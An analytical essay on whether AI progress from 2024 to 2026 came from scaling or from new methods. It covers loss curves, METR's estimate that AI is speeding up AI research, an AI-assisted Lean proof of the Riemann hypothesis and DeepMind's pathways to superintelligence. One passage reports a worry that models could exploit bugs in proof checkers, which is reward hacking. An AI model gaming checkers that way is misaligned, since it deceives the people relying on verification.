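Todd's forecasters predicted what AI would achieve by a certain date, whereas the AAAI respondents judged whether one route would lead to AGI. Progress that beats nearly every forecast therefore doesn't refute the critics of scaling. A score of 94% on FrontierMath, for example, doesn't show how the developers achieved it.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a score S depends on compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the methods A:

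S = f(C × A).

If a forecaster expects the product of compute and efficiency to grow tenfold and it grows a hundredfold, the extra factor of ten could come from ten times more compute than she expected, methods ten times more efficient, or a little over three times of each. The score would be the same in all three cases because it depends only on the product.

Todd attributes progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute used while answering, and the software that lets a model work as an agent. He argued in March 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Of these, the 2020 formulas described only the scaling of pretraining. Developers can also scale the other three, but each had to be invented or greatly improved first.

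The pattern of errors also suggests that methods mattered. Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks are easiest to build, while most were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth and employment. That is roughly what one would expect if training on checkable answers caused much of the surprise. However, developers also put a lot of compute into those two fields, and economies change slowly for many other reasons, so the pattern isn't proof.

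Whether the progress since 2024 supports the critics depends on whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers counts as a new method. If it does, the progress supports their view that scaling would need other methods too, but if it was already one of the "current AI approaches" in early 2025, the progress is evidence against them. The forecasts can't settle this because hardly any of them specified the method. Settling it requires measurements of how much compute the newer models used and how much more their methods achieved with the same compute.

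## How much of the progress came from scale, 2024–2026

Researchers put compute and methods on one scale by asking how much compute a better method saves. Effective compute is the amount of compute that would have produced the same result with the methods of some reference year. If C is the compute a developer really used, and A is how many times less compute today's methods need than the old ones, then

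effective compute = C × A.

A is algorithmic efficiency, which covers every improvement other than more compute, including better network designs, cleaner data and better ways to divide a compute budget. Chinchilla improved only A, since it beat Gopher with about the same compute.

### Six times less compute each year

Measuring A over several years requires a measure of ability that lasts that long, and most tests become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining many tests together. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests and gave each model an ability m and each test a difficulty d and a slope s, so that the predicted score is

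1 / (1 + exp(−s(m − d))).

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4o, with an estimated ability of 1.77, should score 28%, GPT-4.5 (2.09) 59%, and o3 (2.51) 88%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if enough other models took both of their tests. The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of these estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

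Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. They describe their figure as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. At that rate, a result that takes 36 units of compute today would take one unit in two years.

Because C and A multiply, their shares of progress must be calculated on a logarithmic scale. If developers also used four times as much compute each year, effective compute would grow 24-fold, and better methods would account for log 6 / log 24, or 56%, of the growth. A weakness of the estimate is that it treats ability as a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall ability predicted and worse on a test with images. Training aimed at the tests themselves would also count as a gain in efficiency, even if the model got no better at anything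 else.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The formula also uses the same A for every model size, which is wrong for some methods. For example, writing out intermediate steps helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more.

For example, suppose C is compute measured in units of one small training run, and the avoidable part of the loss is C^−0.05 with an old method and C^−0.06 with a new one. The new method then does as well with C units as the old one would with C^1.2 units.

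| Compute used | Compute the old method would need | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 10-fold |
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 100-fold |

Somebody who tried the new method on a very small model would conclude that it was useless. If a laboratory goes from 100,000 units of compute with the old method to 10 billion with the new one, its effective compute rises from 100,000 to a trillion, or 10-million-fold. If the laboratory adds the compute first, compute supplies a factor of 100,000 and the method a factor of 100. If it changes the method first, the method supplies a factor of 10 and compute a factor of a million. On a logarithmic scale, the method's share is two-sevenths in the first case and one-seventh in the second, and there is no fact about which order is right.

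There may be no single answer to how much of the progress came from scale. If much of the sixfold yearly gain depended on new ideas and more compute together, part of it would not have happened without the growth in compute. In that case, critics who credit the whole gain to new ideas claim too much, as do advocates of scaling who credit the whole joint effect to compute.

### The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

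Until November 2026, outsiders had to guess how much pretraining had improved at the leading companies. Then Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, pretraining loss is the measure of progress to watch.

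OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code held out of training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the curve as evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining has not levelled off.

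Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models still improved greatly in those years. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

The shape of the curve may be misleading. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that it is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. The company also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could shift the figures if nobody corrected for it.

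Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was the first-named researcher on the 2020 paper that introduced the scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

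The loss figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then stayed there for two more models. In 2026 it fell from 0.250 in April to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. OpenAI's loss fell to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Only the changes within each company's series are meaningful, because the two companies' figures are not comparable.

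### Where loss and ability part

The table shows the loss alongside two measures of ability, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (as reported by 机器之心) and a measure from Epoch AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability (Anthropic's index) | Ability (Epoch AI's index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
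| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), also called 3.6 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

With better pretraining, GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored about ten points higher on Anthropic's index. This gain counts against the claim that scaling pretraining had stopped working by early 2025. But o1 gained more than 15 points over GPT-4o with practically no change in the loss, and o3 gained 22. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either model but scored lower, and Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap. Scores also rose by more than ten points across the three Claude Sonnet models while the loss stayed the same.

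The gains at constant loss must have come from changes made after pretraining. Developers changed several things at once, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. They used more reinforcement learning, much of it on checkable answers, and the models wrote far more tokens before answering. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought was a new method when OpenAI introduced it. But once a developer has the method, more of the same training and longer chains of thought are both forms of scaling, so some of the improvement from o1 to o3 may have come from scaling.

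Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete also sped up by 40% from October 2024. Epoch AI connects the change with the rise of reasoning models. In its longer analysis, one of four measures, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and reinforcement learning had not concentrated on that kind of work. This is what one would expect if reinforcement learning caused the faster progress and helped only on tasks similar to those used in training, although one exception is weak evidence.

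In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast, but its models' ability scores showed no comparable jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, published in a note on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. Nobody can yet predict how much a given fall in loss will improve ability.

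### Methods ahead of compute

The 2020 formulas tied the loss to model size, data and compute, but a developer can also lower it with better data or a better network. A falling loss therefore doesn't show how much of the progress came from scale. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in ability in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases much less. Sam McCandlish, another of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws, added that people usually overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models take.

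A rough calculation also suggests that better methods contributed more than added compute. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations uses about 170 times Chinchilla's compute. If methods improved sixfold a year for the four years and eight months between Chinchilla and November 2026, they multiplied effective compute by about another 4,000. On a logarithmic scale, methods then account for about 62% of the growth in effective compute. This calculation extends Ho and colleagues' estimate beyond the period they studied, ignores methods that help only at scale, and starts from a model that another company built. Still, compute would have to have grown far more than 170-fold to account for the larger share.

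Kaplan even thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to 机器之心, the compute goes into experiments, model-written training data and reinforcement learning. Compute used to test ideas is not counted in C for the final model, but it helps to produce A, so a good part of the improvement in methods depended on scale.

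### AI's part in its own development

AI now helps people find some of the new methods. The most detailed outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

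The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the ability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, in which case the all-developer figure would understate it.

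*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, the speed-up makes up half of the present pace, so AI's help accounts for about 40% of the total. On this simple reading, people and compute would still have produced more than half of Anthropic's progress in the autumn of 2026 without the additional help from AI.

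Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, and reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's public statement also suggested a smaller speedup than the private figures did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute, which would help a good deal in working out how much of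 the progress came from scale.

Another estimate starts from what researchers produce. Anthropic's code output had risen about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. METR's Thomas Kwa used standard economic models to estimate the effect on overall research output. In the simplest model, if coding used to take a share β of a researcher's time and code output rises by a factor M, research output rises by M^β. With M = 8 and β = 1/2, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa presents this conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that the additional code is as useful as the old code, which is doubtful now that code is so easy to write.

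Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and many people expected that judgement to stay with humans longer than coding would. A fair test would have an AI design the experiments and draw the conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them, so that better programming could not give the AI an advantage. Human experts would attempt the same tasks, and the test would compare how much compute each side needed to reach the same result.

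An AI that learned twice as much from each experiment would help a laboratory as much as doubling its compute for experiments. But choosing what to try on a task somebody has already set is easier than deciding that the field needs a different kind of network, as the inventors of the transformer did.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires a loop in which better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

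If each improvement in AI doubles the speed of research, progress can still either accelerate or slow down, depending on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Suppose each improvement multiplies research speed by r, but the next one takes h times as much work to find. Each step then takes h/r times as long as the one before. If the first step takes a year, r = 2 and h = 1.5, the steps last 12, 9, about 7 months and so on, and even an endless series of them would be over within four years. If h is 2.2 instead, each step takes 10% longer than the last, so progress slows down even though AI keeps speeding up research.

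In 2014, the writer Ramez Naam gave a reason to expect the slower one. Intel already had tens of thousands of people using an enormous number of computers to design better chips, and the new chips went into the computers that helped design the next ones. This did not lead to runaway progress, because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last. In the terms above, h kept up with r.

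Intel's loop is a good example, but its engineers were a slow part that no chip could speed up. A faster processor shortened a simulation but not the meeting about its results. AI that could write the code, choose the experiments and interpret them would take over the engineers' part too. METR also looked for signs of what Naam described. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

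Some doubt remains. Experiments take compute and time however good the researcher is, and finding methods that work only at large scale requires large experiments. If coding took half of a researcher's time and the rest could not be sped up, instantaneous coding would at most double the pace. METR's evidence supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but it comes mainly from tasks with clear answers, over about a year, at a company that chose what the public could see. Whether r will stay above h depends on research that nobody has done yet, so Cotra's claim remains conditional on it.

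### Whether new methods count as scaling "alone"

The evidence from 2024 to 2026 counts against the narrow reading, in which scale and people's own judgements are enough. OpenAI's largest gains in ability at constant loss came with a new kind of training, and the people best placed to know say that methods have contributed more than compute. The broad reading is consistent with some of this evidence because it allows automatic checks, so scaling up o1's kind of training once it had been invented counts as scaling with feedback that people set up. But neither reading allows for new methods, and a sixfold gain in efficiency every year reflects a great many of them.

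An advocate of scaling can answer that the methods also came from scale. Laboratories find them by running experiments on large amounts of compute, and AI built through earlier scaling and feedback increasingly runs those experiments. This argument has some merit. If AI found every further improvement, people would need to supply only chips, electricity and goals, and it would be natural to say that scaling had led to superintelligence.

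Scaling alone would still not have been enough, because a network design that Claude discovers is as much a change of method as one that a person discovers. A laboratory that refused to adopt it and just trained the old design for longer would fall behind. As AI does more of the research, it becomes more plausible that progress no longer needs human ideas, but not that it no longer needs new ideas at all. On METR's figures, Anthropic still needed human ideas in October 2026.

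## Results beyond human experts and the step to superintelligence, 2026

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee told Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Claude failed, though Anthropic reported progress on a related problem. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he and Claude had found together. The step to superintelligence requires results that go beyond the best human experts, and this proof is the clearest one so far in any field.

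### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard function, li(x), estimates how many there are below x. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that for every x above 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than

√x · ln x / (8π).

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the Riemann hypothesis would limit the error in estimating that count to about 1.1 million. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a function called zeta, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line. In August, Claude raised the known minimum share of zeros on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

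*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement about simpler objects called function fields. That proof depends on counting the same zero many times, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the harder setting where they might work again. He and Claude then tried to replace the repeated counting with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that a sum of length X needed a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

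Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, objects to the idea that AI solved the problem alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have managed without him. He is right about the guidance, but one success can't show whether it was necessary. Alpöge and Claude together also solved a problem that the best mathematicians had worked on without AI for 167 years.

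Alpöge released his proof as code rather than as an ordinary paper. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Because a valid proof can still prove the wrong statement, volunteers wrote the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file, using a definition that experts had already vetted. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of these checkers took less than half an hour.

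Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried a model might exploit a bug instead of writing the required proof. This would be reward hacking in a field that seems almost immune to it. Breitner has not seen a model try this unless asked to. He wrote con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. The checker comes with its own proof that it can't accept a false result, provided that set theory is sound.

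A human attempt shows how much a proof's format matters. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician posted a draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI on a generalised form of the hypothesis. The 940-page draft is written in ordinary mathematics, which no program can simply accept or reject. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), readers using several AI models reported problems within hours.

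### Results that needed less from people

Other AI results from the same autumn needed less guidance than Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had given. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits what quantum computers can do. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean confirmed the proof, and Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named, wrote that human experts have since gone through it and understood it.

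Later that month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cheapest cable layout that reaches every house in a town. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. Aaronson relates in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three credit GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas and say their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

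On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from a single agent and a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of each very roughly at $100 to $1,000. About 63% of the results were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. Of all the results, 42% came with complete Lean certificates. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, so slower checking was still needed.

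These models do more than search for counterexamples, which takes persistence more than insight. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found a similar share across the field. Among the 300 open problems that papers mention most often, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Of the top 100 problems, 32 were solved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

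The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that he said could hardly be further apart. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes him calling the solutions "deeply creative". In experiments by Abreu and colleagues, small models had the most difficulty combining ideas from separate experts. Sauer's examples are good evidence that newer systems can do this, but weaker evidence that they can invent the ideas themselves.

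AI systems look less capable on a fixed test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five of them on 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and chosen for interest and difficulty, with $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Newer models would probably do better, but even OpenAI's unreleased model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten of its 4,000 problems. A system that fails at most hard problems can still outdo the whole mathematics profession, because it can try thousands of them and a proof checker can pick out many of the successes.

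### Work without a quick check

In response to the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky predicted, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, AI should do best in mathematics, nearly as well in programming, and less well where tests are slow or depend on opinion.

METR's measurements of longer tasks only partly fit this. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported on 20 November that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. They were about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

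METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. This suggests that progress isn't limited to tasks that can be checked automatically, although it doesn't show that progress on other tasks is equally fast. A programmer can measure whether new code runs 10% faster, but two experienced managers may disagree about whether a strategy memo has improved and by how much.

On 24 November, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models usually do this job, and they still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Each protein was meant to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Laboratory tests gave evidence of binding for all five targets, and UA.News, summarising a report in Nature, put the share of designs that bound at about 11%. At that rate, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has roughly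 a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds, if the designs' chances are independent. That is useful, but binding is an early step towards a medicine, and showing that a medicine works in patients takes years.

Some parts of mathematics are slow too. The Riemann proof passed its main checks within about a day, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". No program can check whether an explanation is illuminating. Terence Tao distinguishes a theorem's first proof from its right proof, and wants mathematicians to give more credit for finding the right one. Alpöge expects others to simplify his argument a great deal. If AI soon writes a version that a graduate student can follow, that will be evidence that its abilities go beyond what a proof checker can reward.

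Results beyond human experts have mostly come in fields where work can be checked, but the compute that developers have put into mathematics and programming is another reason for this pattern. Superhuman work is also much easier to notice when it can be scored reliably. If a model wrote the best history of the Korean War ever written, historians might argue for 20 years about whether it was the best.

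### DeepMind's scaling pathway

These results come from particular fields, whereas *From AGI to ASI* asks what would carry a system from roughly human level to beyond large groups of experts in virtually everything. Of its four pathways, scaling, new paradigms, collectives of AI agents and AI that improves AI, the first depends on effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates:

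1.5 (better chips) × 2.5 (more investment) × 3 (more efficient algorithms) = 11.25.

They round this down to ten. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for a decade, it would increase ten-billion-fold, enough to run more copies of any present AI system than there are people on Earth. They also calculate that if the compute cost of a fixed task falls by three-quarters each year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

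However, more efficient algorithms are new methods, so they don't count as scaling in the strict sense. Without them, growth is 3.75-fold a year, or about 550,000-fold over a decade. The growth in DeepMind's scaling pathway from more and better hardware alone is therefore nearly 20,000 times smaller than the ten-billion-fold figure.

It is also unclear how much the additional compute would improve AI systems. Genewein and colleagues note that if each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, progress will be steady but slow, while if ability grows in proportion to compute, it will grow exponentially. More capable systems may also need more compute per copy, so a developer might be able to run far fewer copies than the arithmetic implies.

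*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) summarises the main frictions, several of which apply directly to scaling. Developers may run short of good data, or of money for larger training runs, and research may yield less for the same effort. Governments may deliberately slow development. Another friction is the abstraction barrier, where a system trained to imitate human descriptions may inherit human concepts and never form better ones. The last is the embodied bottleneck, where a system can improve only as fast as the slowest physical test of its ideas.

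The Riemann proof slightly weakens the case for the abstraction barrier. Claude contributed an idea that surprised an expert, but the proof used concepts that mathematicians already had. The proof is not evidence for or against the embodied bottleneck, because proving a theorem requires no physical test.

### A million copies

A million copies of a human-level system might together be superintelligent even if no single copy is. The argument is strongest for problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Suppose a system solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. If a million copies each try once, they will produce about 100 correct solutions, and a proof checker will find them. Without a checker, those solutions would be hard to pick out from the roughly 999,900 wrong ones. Choosing the most common answer wouldn't help if the copies tended to make the same mistake, which copies of one model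 are likely to do.

Dividing the work also has limits. If a share s of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, n copies can finish it at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one.

| Share of work that must be done in order | Speed-up with 100 copies | Speed-up with a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 |

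If 5% of the work must be done in sequence, the last 999,900 copies add little. Ramez Naam's example of Intel's chip designers suggests that human organisations have the same problem.

An advocate can answer that the copies would also think faster, but this would shorten only sequential reasoning, not the time cells take to grow. If the decade that DeepMind's imaginary experts spend on one problem includes two years of experiments that nobody can speed up or run side by side, no number of copies can finish in one year by the same route. They would need better judgement to find a route with fewer experiments.

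OpenAI had earlier used swarms of 10,000 agents in mathematics, according to Leech and colleagues, but the October results needed only about three hours of ordinary compute each. A better model had made most of the agents unnecessary. Many copies were still useful for covering 4,000 problems at once, which no mathematician could do. So a million human-level copies would probably far outperform any organisation at work that divides easily and is quick to check. For other work, the claim that they would be superintelligent has little support unless each copy also gets better.

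### Whether simulation can replace experiments

Even if experiments are the slow part, Timothy B. Lee doubts that simulations can replace them, because an accurate simulation itself requires a lot of real-world data. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he argues that people who expect superintelligence have drawn the wrong lesson from computer chess. The rules of chess or Go are enough to simulate a game exactly, but nobody has comparable rules for how a new drug affects the liver. Researchers would have to build them from measurements, and where those are missing, the simulation would rest on guesses.

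Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful. They think developers may overcome a shortage of data fairly smoothly by using data that AI systems generate as they act in simulations and the real world. Even an inaccurate simulation can save time if it helps researchers choose which experiments to run. Suppose one random protein in 10,000 binds to some target, but 11% of those chosen by a computer method do. Researchers would then need about nine tests per success instead of 10,000.

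But the same 11% also supports Lee, because about eight of every nine designs that looked promising on a computer failed in the laboratory. A model trained only on the computer's predictions would have learned to treat those failures as successes. Heavy training against a flawed simulation would also risk the over-optimisation seen in RLHF.

Ding and Wang think the scarce resource is outside confirmation that something is true, not text, which can be generated without limit. They would train AI agents on commerce, where it is easy to establish whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. They also warn that failures compound over long chains of actions, but their calculation assumes the agent never retries a failed step, which a sensible agent would. Both work at Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces, and records of which supplier delivered on time won't help much with understanding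 liver disease. Their more general point still seems right, because simulation can stretch a supply of real observations, sometimes a very long way, but it can't replace observations of something nobody has measured.

### How far the superintelligence step has come

AI has surpassed any individual at finding proofs, since no mathematician could settle hundreds of open problems across most of the subject in one release. It also compares well with organisations, though by a smaller margin. In six months, people and AI, with AI doing much of the work, resolved more of the 100 most-discussed problems than all the world's mathematicians had in the previous 34 years. People still chose the problems, and a person guided the search in the most famous case.

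The usual definitions of superintelligence require AI to surpass human experts in nearly every field, and these results don't meet that standard. AI matches or beats skilled people at many programming tasks that take a day or more. In protein design, a general-purpose model now does useful work with help from specialised ones, but this is far from surpassing the best biologists. There is least evidence of AI surpassing experts in work such as explaining a proof well or deciding which problem deserves ten years of research.

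METR's trend gives a rough idea of the distance to DeepMind's higher bar. Ten thousand experts working 2,000 hours a year for ten years put in 200 million hours. Going from 27 hours to 200 million takes about 23 doublings, or nearly seven years at the present rate. The calculation is crude because a time horizon is based on tasks that one person could do, that have checkable answers, and that the model completes half the time. A large organisation works on many things at once and often can't tell for years whether it has succeeded. The trend would also have to continue through tasks so long that nobody could afford to pay people to attempt them for comparison.
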